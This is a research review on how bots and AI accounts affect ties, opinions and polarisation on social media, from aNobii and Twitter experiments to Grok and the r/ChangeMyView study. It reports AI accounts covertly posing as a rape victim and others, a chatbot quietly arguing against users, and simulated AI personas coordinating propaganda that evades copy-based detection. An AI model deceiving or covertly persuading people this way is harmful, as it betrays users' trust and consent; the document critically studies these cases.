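aNobii is a social network for book lovers, most of whom were Italian at the time. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014), in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, describe a program that collected data by visiting users' profiles about twice a month from an empty account called lajello. In July 2010 the site began to record such visits in a private guestbook that each user could read. People noticed the silent visitor and wrote to it, and many took it for a person. The account eventually received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people. By December 2011 only one user,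 a well-known writer, had messages from more people.

Aiello and colleagues then tested whether this popularity let the bot influence whom users connected with. One night in November 2011, it sent Italian users about 3,000 suggestions, each naming a person to add as a contact. Software trained to predict which friends of friends would connect chose some of these people, and others were chosen at random. For a quarter of the pairs, the bot also suggested the user to the other person.

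Within 36 hours, 361 users had made at least one new tie, and 52% of them had followed the bot's suggestion. Aiello and colleagues call this a 52% success rate, but it leaves out everyone who made no new tie. About 188 people followed a suggestion, or about 6% of the suggestions sent. The rate might have been higher if the site's administrators had not suspended the account and deleted the messages soon afterwards.

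Some of these people would have connected anyway, because the software picked pairs who were likely to, and without a comparison group that got no messages, there is no way to tell how many. The random suggestions are a better test, since two random users of a site with about 180,000 members would hardly ever connect on a given day. Random names made up about two-fifths of the suggestions but only 11% of the successes. Fewer than 2% of the random suggestions led to a tie, about 21 in all.

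The random suggestions were also the most likely to create bridging ties between communities, because a tie between friends of friends usually adds to an existing circle. Aiello and colleagues found that the software's suggestions worked at least twice as well as random ones, so the bot was better at adding ties within communities than between them. Suggestions worked best when both people received one, often because the two then started talking.

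A similar test on Twitter in 2011 had less clear results. A group called the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation launched nine bots, each assigned 300 users, to get those users to follow one another. The bots posted messages telling a user that he or she would like another user. New ties among the users rose by about 43% compared with the 33 days before the launch.

Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, examined what had happened before each new tie. They excluded pairs who had already been in direct contact. Among the rest, new ties rose from about 3.4 to 4.9 a day. Of these daily ties, 0.33 were between people previously linked only by a bot, and another 0.29 were between people linked by both a bot and another user. Even if the bots caused all of these ties, they would account for only about 40% of the increase.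 About half the new ties had no visible cause. All 2,700 users were targets, so there was no control group, and Mitter and colleagues found no evidence that the bots caused the rise.

### How aNobii's readers divided over the bot

The suggestions on aNobii also started an argument among users, who quickly set up two opposing groups. One, named "Hands off lajello", reached 102 members, and the other, which complained about lajello's unrequested advice, reached 72. Among members of the two groups, 74% of social ties joined people in the same faction. When Aiello and colleagues shuffled the ties at random while keeping how many each person had made, the figure was 52%. This gives an assortativity of (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.46.

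The factions seem to have followed ties that already existed, since users had built up their contacts over months or years, whereas the two groups appeared right after the messages. Aiello and colleagues conclude that the bot revealed hidden clusters. As further evidence, they ran an algorithm that finds communities from ties alone, and matched 80% of members to the right faction. This figure slightly overstates the algorithm's accuracy, because it found more than two clusters and the researchers merged them according to which faction held the majority in each. For comparison, assigning everyone to the larger faction would have been right about 59% of the time.

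The researchers published only one set of tie counts, so they can't rule out that some allies became friends during the argument. The pattern could also have arisen without any earlier disagreement among readers, if people who were already friends persuaded one another to take the same view of lajello.

In either case, the bot divided opinion about itself, but there was no sign that people sorted themselves into new circles or lost friends. The dispute also prompted users who had never exchanged messages to discuss the bot on each other's pages. A few created empty accounts that imitated it. The two factions together made up only about one in a thousand users, so the split is weak evidence about aNobii as a whole.

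### Accounts that support a party

aNobii's readers argued about a bot with no known opinions. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, tested how people respond to a stranger with a visible party. They created eight bots that looked like ordinary American users, half supporting the Democrats and half the Republicans. Each bot also retweeted political posts from its own side. The researchers randomly assigned 842 users who had shared posts from Fox News or the left-leaning channel MSNBC to receive a follow from one of the bots, and recorded who followed it back.

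In a Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference, and the strength of support displayed in a bot's profile made no clear difference. The researchers had planned for the bots to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter stopped them from following anyone else after two days.

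The paper attributes the result to shared party itself. But the bots differed in their posts as well as their stated party, so some users may have been responding to the posts.

Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) measured blocking in two further experiments, reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*. Unlike declining to follow an account, blocking it prevents later contact. On Twitter, a blocked account could not follow or message the person who had blocked it, and its posts no longer appeared in that person's feed.

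In the first experiment, in December 2020, bots followed 2,010 politically active users. Users were about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the other party as one from their own. The blocking rates were about 6% and about 0.5%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. The ratio is large mainly because users rarely blocked bots from their own party.

The second experiment, in 2022, added bots with no political identity. The paper gives the sample as 2,003 users, although its statistics imply about 4,000. The reported ratios and differences correspond to roughly these rates:

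| Account that followed the user | Users who followed it back | Users who blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Same party | 17% | 2% |
| No party | 12% | 2% |
| Other party | 4.5% | 9% |

Most people ignored the bots, whatever their party. Users were about twice as likely to block a bot from the other party as to form a tie with it, while a bot with no party gained about six ties for every block. Blocking is a serious problem for an agent meant to connect political opponents, because anyone who blocks it will also miss its later messages and introductions.

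Democrats blocked the other side more readily than Republicans did. In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block a Republican bot as a Democratic one, while Republicans were about three times as likely to block a Democratic bot as a Republican one. In the second, users from both parties blocked opponents about four times as often as they blocked neutral accounts, though the difference between the parties was still significant.

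The bots' posts probably explain much of this gap. The Republican bots shared material from less reliable sources, with a stronger political slant and slightly more toxic language. When Martel and colleagues showed 606 people profiles without any posts, participants were still about three times as likely to say they would block a political opponent as a neutral account, but the parties no longer differed detectably. Among 96 people who chose to block a profile in this and a similar survey, the most common reason (27%) was never wanting to see the account's posts. Only 5% wanted to hide their own posts from it. An agent that posted less, or posted better material, might therefore keep more of its contacts across party lines.

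Friendly gestures from an account that supports the other party may lead users to block it before it can correct them. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, had bots reply with a fact-check link to 1,586 Twitter users who had shared false news. Some of the bots had followed the user and liked three of their posts a day earlier. When these bots supported the other party, 18% of their corrections failed to arrive, compared with 4–6% in the other conditions. The researchers think that users had blocked the bots in the meantime.

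When the bot and the user supported the same party, the gestures raised the response rate to the correction by 6.6 percentage points, although many of the additional responses may have been hostile. Without any earlier contact, sharing the user's party made no detectable difference. An agent trying to reach opponents might do better to start by saying something useful than by following them.

All these experiments recorded ties between people and bots, which are not part of the human-only network. They show whom people are willing to accept, and so how sorting by party can arise from individual choices, but they do not show that any two people gained or lost a tie. The bots in the blocking experiments posed as white men, and users might respond differently to an account that openly identified itself as AI.

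### Bots with no political preference

An agent with no party affiliation would avoid most blocks, but it might not stay between the two camps for long. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) ran 15 bots on Twitter from July to December 2019. These "drifters" posted, liked, retweeted, followed and unfollowed at random, drawing on sources such as their own feeds and contacts. They could not tell a liberal post from a conservative one.

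The drifters differed only in where they started. Three drifters began by following each of five news outlets, listed here from left to right: *The Nation* (left), *The Washington Post* (centre-left), *USA Today*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Breitbart News* (right). Each drifter also followed ten random accounts connected to its first outlet.

After five months, most drifters had contacts who shared news from the same political side as their first outlet. The two clear exceptions were one that started on the centre-left and became connected to many conservatives, and one that started on the centre-right and ended up among liberals after it happened to follow CNN. The drifters that started with *The Nation* moved towards the centre, along with the people around them.

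An account can therefore end up in a politically uniform group without preferring its own side. A drifter that picks new contacts through existing ones tends to stay near its starting point in the network, and it gains followers who do prefer their own side. Chen and colleagues found no strong or consistent evidence that Twitter's feed favoured either party, although they could not test the effect of its friend suggestions. An agent with no political aim could join one community through its existing contacts and never connect that community to another.

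Contacts of the drifters that started with *Breitbart News* were also more likely to have ties to one another than contacts of those that started with *USA Today*. For drifters that started on the left, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Each group had only three drifters and one outlet, so the comparison may reflect something particular to *Breitbart News* or its readers.

Some of those contacts were probably bots too. Drifters that started at either political extreme followed accounts with higher scores for likely automation than drifters that started in the centre did. The density figures include such accounts, so the ties among the people around a drifter could have been sparser than they appear. The experiment also shows only what happened to the drifters. Fifteen accounts could hardly have changed the communities they joined, and the researchers kept the number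 low partly to avoid changing them.

### Showing people the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, used payment to overcome people's reluctance to follow opponents. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and other organisations on the opposite side, though participants did not know this when they agreed. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans offered the money accepted.

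Participants rated ten policy statements before and after the experiment, giving a score from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative). Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not (about a tenth of a standard deviation). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. The bot therefore slightly increased opinion polarisation by moving Republicans to the right.

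The estimates are larger for Republicans who paid more attention. The figure is 0.19 for those who followed the bot all month, 0.31 for those who answered some of the weekly questions about its posts, and 0.60 for the 53 who answered all of them. It looks as though closer attention caused a stronger reaction, but the method produces much of this pattern by itself:

effect on those who complied = average effect on everyone offered the bot / share who complied

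Of the 316 Republicans offered the bot, 121 answered some but not all of the questions. Dividing the overall shift of 0.12 by 121/316 gives the published figure of 0.31. This calculation assumes that the bot affected only the group being measured, so the same overall shift gives a larger estimate for a smaller group. The assumption cannot hold for all the groups at once, so 0.12 is the safest figure to rely on.

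Bail and colleagues could not determine why Republicans reacted as they did. The bots mostly passed on messages from prominent people and organisations, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so participants may have been reacting against elites. They may also have been reacting to seeing more political content of any kind, or more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities. The researchers warn against assuming that the effect would be the same in other settings.

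Research on factual corrections gives further reason for caution. Bail and colleagues mention two studies that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that corrections strengthen false beliefs, and Martel and colleagues note that corrections almost never do this in survey experiments. These results do not directly contradict the Twitter experiment, because a single correction is very different from a month of partisan messages.

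In a longer field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted towards the opposing view by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

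The two experiments differ in too many ways for Kalla's result to count as a failed replication. One used a private chatbot and the other a stream of posts by rival politicians, and a single economic policy may matter less to people's political identity than a whole party platform. Kalla's result still shows that weeks of contact with opposing arguments does not always drive people further apart. Neither paper reports whether participants changed whom they followed or talked to.

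### Undisclosed bots and research ethics

The best-known field experiment with language models took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" when an argument changes their view. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts there for about four months. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. iAfrica reports that a draft of the findings described the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

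A delta records one person's response to one argument, not whether the change of mind lasted or whether the two users ever spoke again. The researchers were testing persuasion, so their results provide almost no evidence about social ties.

The experiment might also have made the community's members suspicious of one another. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to humans. Bots could plausibly fragment a community this way, but the reports on the experiment give no figures on whether members left or posted less.

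The accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the study was important enough to justify this and would have been impossible with disclosure. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI included a false statement that users had given informed consent.

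A university ethics committee had approved the project, but this did little to protect the researchers after the moderators made the project public. Retraction Watch reports that the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first told the moderators that the findings were too important to suppress. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The moderators were open to research and had worked with other researchers who asked first.

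Earlier experiments had also used undisclosed bots, although their deceptions were less intimate. The university committee that reviewed the follow-back, blocking and fact-checking experiments waived the consent requirement because people who knew about the bots would have behaved differently. Martel and colleagues did not tell the fact-checked users afterwards, because they had no way to message those users privately and a public notice would have let each user's followers see that the user had shared false news.

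Other researchers deceived people less. Chen and colleagues also had a waiver, but gave their drifters the names and pictures of fictional robots. Bail and colleagues obtained consent, though they did not tell participants what the bots would post. Some experiments need no invented person. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) gives the example of a bot that upvotes random posts to test whether early popularity makes a post more popular later.

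Platforms have also cut experiments short, including those on aNobii and Twitter, so researchers have rarely been able to observe effects over months. Yet as of November 2026, Reddit asks for proof that an account belongs to a person only if it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). It may therefore be harder for researchers who follow the rules to study undisclosed agents than for others to deploy them.

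Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, compare seven ways of running experiments on social media. They rate experiments with researcher-run accounts on closed platforms low on compliance with ethical, legal and platform rules. They propose instead working on open platforms such as Bluesky, where researchers can build their own feeds, apps or moderation tools and ask people to opt in. This makes consent easier to obtain, but volunteers may differ from other users, and changing a feed differs from adding an agent to a community.

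No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how language-model accounts affect ties between people on a live platform. The nearest evidence comes from *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), which used a staged network where participants chose whom to follow, including a bot that argued for accurate beliefs. Those who followed the bot tended to move closer to the truth. Participants also tended to follow people who agreed with the bot, and ties increasingly linked similar people during the experiment.

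## Observational studies of bots in political movements and elections

Platforms have cut short several experiments that used researchers' own accounts, so evidence about longer-term effects comes mostly from bots that other people deployed. Li and colleagues looked for such effects by measuring ties between people during the Black Lives Matter protests that followed George Floyd's death in 2020, and again three months later.

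### Black Lives Matter, from June to September 2020

The researchers collected tweets about the protests posted on 7–8 June, just after the largest day of demonstrations. They counted a tie whenever one account retweeted or quoted another, and kept only the core of the network, where every account had ties to at least two others in the core. They then built networks for the same accounts from two days in May and two days in September.

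Li and colleagues measured cohesion in two ways. For 3,291 people, they calculated the change in clustering among each person's human contacts between June and September. A person's exposure was the number of ties those contacts had to bots in June. The researchers left out the person's own ties to bots, because people choose whom they retweet. For about 650 communities, they calculated the change in the density of ties among the human members. A community's exposure was the share of all possible ties between its people and its bots that existed in June.

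Greater exposure preceded larger losses on both measures. The table shows the coefficients from the paper's appendix, with standard errors in brackets. Each row keeps the controls from the row above.

| Controls in the model | Clustering in 3,291 personal networks | Density in 642 communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.282 (0.030) | −0.871 (0.154) |
| Earlier clustering or density | −0.028 (0.017), not significant | −0.894 (0.164) |
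| Account characteristics and, for communities, number of people | −0.040 (0.018) | −0.705 (0.184) |
| Support for the movement | −0.028 (0.018), not significant | −0.691 (0.183) |

The two columns use different scales, so their sizes are not comparable.

In the personal networks, controlling for earlier clustering removes 90% of the relationship. Adding characteristics such as an account's age makes the relationship significant again, and then adding support for the movement makes it lose significance. An estimate whose significance changes so easily with the controls is weak evidence. Li and colleagues checked whether overlap between the personal networks had distorted the third row, and the coefficient stayed at −0.040.

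The community result is more robust. Controlling for the number of people and their account characteristics reduces it by about a fifth, but it remains significant. Stricter definitions of a bot reduce it further, to about −0.41, which is still significant. The third row implies that a community with the median level of exposure lost about 7 percentage points more density than one with no exposure. That is about two of the 28 possible ties in a group of eight people. This calculation assumes that the researchers added 1 to exposure and took the natural logarithm, which would fit the published numbers.

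### Were supporters hit hardest?

Li and colleagues conclude that the losses were concentrated among the movement's supporters. They used GPT-3.5 to score each person's earlier tweets from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and counted people above the median of 0.6 as supporters. The other group, which the paper labels "detractors", therefore included people with mildly favourable scores such as 0.5.

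For the personal networks, the appendix gives these slopes:

slope for everyone else = 0.154

slope for supporters = 0.154 − 0.216 = −0.062

After contact with bots, supporters' contacts became less closely connected to one another (lower clustering), while clustering increased among the contacts of people who were less keen on the movement, with a steeper slope. A theory that bots wear away human ties would have to account for that increase.

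The difference between supporters and others is also fragile. In the communities, it is not significant under any of the three definitions of a bot. In the personal networks, it shrinks from −0.216 to −0.038 (standard error 0.044) when the September data include only tweets about Black Lives Matter. That check left only 714 people, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, the evidence for the claim about supporters is much weaker than the evidence for the claim about communities.

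### Other reasons a community might thin out

Nobody assigned bots to communities at random. A viral video of a march, for example, might attract both bots and hundreds of strangers who retweet one another for a weekend and then return to their usual topics. Their community would show heavy bot exposure in June and a steep loss of members by September even if the bots had no effect on anyone.

The way the researchers chose communities also makes some decline likely. They built communities from close-knit sets of four accounts on the two busiest days, and groups picked at their densest will usually be less dense later. Under the same assumption about the logarithm, the simplest model in the appendix predicts that a community with no exposure to bots lost about 6 percentage points of density. According to the text of the paper, however, such communities did not change on average once their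 size is taken into account.

This expected decline could produce a false link with bots if the densest groups also had the most contact with them, as may be true of small groups. The smallest qualifying community with a bot has three people and one bot, all tied to one another. Density among the people and exposure are then both 1, so density can only fall. Larger groups tend to have lower values of both. The models adjust for the number of people and for density in May, but not for density in June, which is what matters here.

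The analysis of personal networks may have adjusted for the right baseline. The paper describes this baseline as clustering in May, yet people with a higher baseline lost far more clustering afterwards. That would be strange for a May measurement, since people with close-knit contacts in May should often still have them in September, but it would be natural for a June measurement. If the baseline was in fact clustering in June, the one analysis that adjusts for the starting point is also the one in which the effect of bots nearly disappears.

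The three periods are also hard to compare, because the June network contains only tweets about the protests, whereas the May and September networks contain everything the same accounts retweeted. Li and colleagues chose this design to test whether ties outlasted interest in the topic. When they restricted all three periods to tweets about Black Lives Matter, the community coefficient grew in magnitude to −1.018, so the mismatch does not explain the main result.

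Only about 60% of the accounts classed as human appeared in the September data, and only 5% retweeted anything about Black Lives Matter. The community measure keeps the same members throughout, so anyone inactive on those two days in September counts as having lost every tie. The personal networks avoid this problem by including only people active in all three periods, but these people make up about one in eight of the core's human accounts.

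The May and September data were of the same kind, and between those months density among people in the network as a whole rose from 0.000073 to 0.000090 and average clustering from 0.028 to 0.030. Any fragmentation was therefore local, in communities that had formed or tightened during the protests.

Li and colleagues argue that the erosion "has little to do with what bots say". None of their models includes what the bots posted, so this is a guess. Their proposed mechanism, that bots add noise and make talking to people less rewarding, is plausible but also untested. A better test would be to compare communities that lost many bots in a sudden platform purge with similar ones that lost few.

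### When the detector is wrong

Li and colleagues classed 55% of the accounts in the June core as bots, or 42% under their strictest definition. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, cite a much lower estimate for Twitter as a whole, where 9–15% of accounts were automated in 2017. A protest could attract more bots than usual. But if the true share in the core were 15%, the 55% figure would mean that the detector had misclassified at least 47% of the human accounts there as bots.

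Even a good detector makes many mistakes when bots are rare. Suppose that a network has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are bots. A detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the people:

bots flagged = 90% of 100 = 90

people flagged = 10% of 900 = 90

The detector flags 180 accounts, and half of them are human. Deleting them to obtain a human-only network would remove a tenth of the people. If ties were spread evenly, it would also remove about 19% of the ties between people, because a tie remains only if the people at both ends remain (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Ten bots would remain and be counted as people.

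Real detectors have this problem too. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, used a detector that correctly identified 99% of bots in tests but only 88% of people. They report that nearly one in three accounts in a Twitter debate was a bot. If the same error rates held there, the true figure would be closer to one in four. They also report that 92% of the accounts flagged in tests were bots, but all three test figures can be right only if the tests contained more bots than people. In the 1,000-account example, fewer than half the accounts this detector flagged would be bots.

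Researchers also define "bot" differently. Rossetti and Zaman (2023), in *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, counted only accounts that retweeted at an extreme rate. These accounts made up less than 1% of 3.6 million accounts but produced 31% of the tweets. Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, note that detection methods can give markedly different results, which makes studies hard to compare.

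In the Black Lives Matter data, the most likely detection error is to mistake a person who retweets all day at the height of a protest for a bot. If both of Li and colleagues' detection methods made this error, part of the "bot exposure" was contact with very excited people, whose ties to everyone else would probably have faded by September anyway.

### Extinction Rebellion and the mood of activists

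The same research group had earlier studied Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, with a design better suited to cause and effect. In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), they took 303 Twitter users who had replied to, mentioned or commented on a bot in late 2019. They compared them with 184 users who had similar profiles but no such contact, over the 30 days before and the 30 days after. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts whatever change both groups shared:

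effect = change among exposed users − change among matched users

For example, if exposed users' mood fell by 0.10 on some scale and matched users' mood fell by 0.04, the estimated effect would be −0.06.

People's tweets became more negative after contact with a bot. The effect was strongest among people who had been neutral about the protests and undetectable among opponents. People tweeted more after contact with "astroturf" bots, which imitate grassroots political support, and less after contact with other kinds.

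Support for the movement barely changed. Among exposed users, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% of the matched users. This is little sign of opinion polarisation, although the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those for Black Lives Matter, because the two studies measured different things. The climate study counted tweets and scored their mood, but did not record whether people kept retweeting one another. An activist could post as often as before, but more negatively, and still lose ties to others. The negativity might even weaken those ties, though neither study tested this.

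The matched design also has a weakness. People chose whether to reply to a bot, and some who did were probably already in an argument at the time. If the argument soured their mood, the researchers would have wrongly attributed the change to the bot. They also found that bursts of bot activity predicted human activity minutes later in some of the discussions. The bots may have prompted the human activity, or bots and people may have been reacting to the same news, with the bots responding faster.

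### Are bots at the centre of the conversation?

Researchers argued for years about whether bots were well placed to influence anyone. Stella and colleagues studied Twitter during the October 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. Bots produced about 24% of the posts and 39% of the replies. The researchers then identified the core of the network, the accounts that had both retweeted and replied to or mentioned each other, and divided it into supporters and opponents of independence.

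Stella and colleagues measured importance with PageRank, which gives an account a high score when other high-scoring accounts link to it. People scored 1.8 times as high as bots on average, so bots were on the edge of the conversation. But bots directed much of their activity at the same popular people as other users did. The researchers see this as a strategy to gain influence through well-connected accounts, though one would expect the same pattern from a crude program that retweets whatever is popular.

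The bots mostly amplified what people in each camp were already saying, including angry posts on the pro-independence side. Some links between independence and words for fighting or shame appeared only in posts by bots, which is good evidence that bots added inflammatory material. The study did not measure attitudes, so it cannot show whether the bots made the two camps more hostile. It also does not show that there were exactly two camps, because its method divides any network into two.

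González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, returned to the Catalan referendum and added France's Yellow Vest protests of 2018. Their main improvement was to separate out accounts that behaved like bots but were verified by Twitter. These accounts, which belonged mostly to news organisations, journalists and public figures, made up less than 1% of the total but received far more than their share of retweets. Unverified bots were only slightly more central than ordinary people.

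De Domenico co-wrote both papers, and both conclude that bots were not central to the conversation, though the second is usually read as a correction of the first. Stella and colleagues stress that a peripheral bot can still reach a highly connected account. González-Bailón and De Domenico doubt that this had much effect on coverage of the protests, but they did find communities in which people and bots exchanged a lot of content.

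Separating out verified accounts matters for the Black Lives Matter study too, because a newspaper that schedules its tweets can look automated. If that study counted such accounts as bots, a community with high exposure to bots may simply have shared a lot of news.

Bots can be central within a smaller community. Rossetti and Zaman examined who followed whom among Twitter users discussing Donald Trump's first impeachment. Among supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, nearly 10% of accounts were bots, and these acted as hubs for people who had few connections with one another. With the bots removed from the network, many of those people would be isolated. The data cannot show whether the bots drew them away from other people or gave already isolated people accounts to follow.

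The QAnon bots nevertheless had less estimated influence per bot than other political bots, because most of their followers already agreed with them. The estimate comes from a formula combining the follower network, activity and political leaning, so it is closer to a model's prediction than to an observed change in opinion.

In *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media* (2022), Aldayel and Magdy trained software to guess the views of more than 4,000 Twitter users on seven topics, such as abortion and Brexit, from the accounts those users followed or interacted with. They checked how many of the accounts most useful for guessing were bots. Bots played a minor part compared with influential accounts, and following a bot revealed more about a user's views than retweeting or replying to one. However, people may follow a bot because they already agree with it.

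### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

Surveying people before and after contact with such accounts can help show whether it changes their opinions. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to study the 2016 American election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The researchers identified accounts by their sponsor, not by whether software ran them, so the results concern covert influence more than automation.

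The researchers surveyed 1,496 Twitter users several times between April and the election, and matched their answers with the posts in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and ten per cent accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained four posts a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

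Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in views on eight issues, with voting, or with how far apart users thought the two candidates were. For 17 of 18 issue and ideology outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

This is the strongest evidence here on attitudes, but it has clear limits. The people who saw most of the posts were already firm Trump supporters, so their views had little room to shift. A campaign that reached wavering voters might have worked better. The survey questions also did not cover affective polarisation.

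Other research on the Russian accounts is mixed. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a survey from 2017 that found no substantial effect on six attitudes and behaviours. It also cites a working paper in which users changed how often they tweeted and the mood of their tweets after Russian accounts contacted them. This pattern resembles the one for Extinction Rebellion, with some change in behaviour and little in opinion, but the working paper describes its results as correlational.

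Eady and colleagues found that by election day, 75–80% of exposure to the Russian accounts' messages came through retweets by ordinary accounts that users followed. Deleting the Russian accounts from a map of the network would therefore leave most of the ties that carried their messages.

| Study | Ties between people | Contact with bots or covert accounts | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Black Lives Matter | Followed over time | Retweets and quotes | Earlier support only |
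| Li and colleagues, Extinction Rebellion | Not measured | Replies, mentions and comments | Mood and support, judged from tweets |
| Stella and colleagues | One period | Retweets, replies and mentions | Tone of posts only |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | One period | Mainly retweets | Not measured |
| Rossetti and Zaman | One follower network | Follows and retweets | Political side, judged from tweets |
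| Aldayel and Magdy | Not measured over time | Follows and interactions | Views at one time |
| Eady and colleagues | Not measured | Posts in users' feeds | Surveys before and after |

Only the Black Lives Matter study tracked ties between people over time, so most of the evidence that bots fragment communities comes from one protest. The Russian study did not measure ties, so it does not contradict this evidence.

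### Grok on X

All those accounts predate modern language models. The most visible new agent is Grok, a chatbot that has replied publicly on X since March 2025 when users tag it. Unlike covert bots, it posts under its own name, so researchers can remove it from network data without a bot detector.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 requests and replies from its first three months. About 80% of the requests came in the middle of a conversation. People mostly wanted information (37%) or a fact-check (18%), while 12.5% asked Grok to take a side or supply arguments in a debate. Only 0.4% used it to harass someone. More than three-quarters of the users in the sample called on it just once, and its replies usually reached small audiences.

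For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered a larger collection of 182,707 conversations from March to October 2025. They found that people often asked Grok to judge political disputes, for example over which Nigerian presidential candidate was most competent. Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. The paper concludes that Grok "systematically discourages active discussion", but this goes too far, because people may ignore a chatbot's answer and carry on arguing with each other. Testing this would require similar conversations without Grok, and the collection contains none.

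The paper does measure ties within each conversation. Most conversations had almost no closed triangles, in which three participants are all linked to one another by replies or mentions, though some small groups were tightly connected. But the paper counts Grok as a participant, so some of the triangles may include it.

Grok could still affect how people work together on X through Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections that appear once enough contributors agree. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that links the launch of Grok and a similar chatbot, Perplexity, to lower use of Community Notes. But Bobek and colleagues found that a request to Grok about a post did not predict whether the post later received a correction. Both findings can be true if volunteers lost interest in Community Notes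 generally, rather than specifically in posts that Grok had discussed. A decline would mean fewer people working out together what is true, which would matter socially as well as for accuracy.

### Coordinated AI personas

A covert network of language models could pose as a crowd of ordinary people, unlike Grok, which answers when someone calls it. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes a simulation with ten of these personas and 40 simulated ordinary users. The personas had to promote an invented candidate and spread a hashtag. Telling them who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them hold strategy meetings. The personas repeated one another's arguments and retweeted posts that were already doing well. The results were similar with 500 agents.

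Because each persona writes its own posts, a detector that looks for copied text would probably miss these personas. The researchers suggest looking for accounts that have no obvious connection but quickly reinforce one another or push nearly identical stories. Real activists do this too, especially during a protest, so the approach could flag people who are just well organised.

Like the platforms used only by agents, the simulation had no human members, so it is better evidence of what an operator could build than of how a community would respond. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tracked ties between people before and after Grok or a network of AI personas entered their community. It is reasonable to worry that language models are already breaking up online communities, but there is almost no direct evidence that they are.

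### Taking opponents for bots

Bots might also harm a community by making people suspect each other. In two experiments, Yan and colleagues asked participants to tell bots from people among 20 Twitter profiles. On average, participants guessed that 32% of social media accounts were bots before the task and 38% after it, although nobody had told them how many of the profiles were bots or whether their answers were right.

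After the task, participants' average confidence in their ability to spot a bot fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Those who grew more confident tended to do worse at the task. Participants thought that bots influenced other people much more than themselves, and the share who wanted the strictest regulation rose from 27% to 39%. The study had no comparison group that skipped the profiles, so some of these shifts may come from answering the same questions twice.

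Participants guessed a higher share of bots than the 9–15% estimated for Twitter as a whole, but a lower share than researchers reported in the core of the Black Lives Matter network. Both ordinary users and researchers may be overestimating the number of bots.

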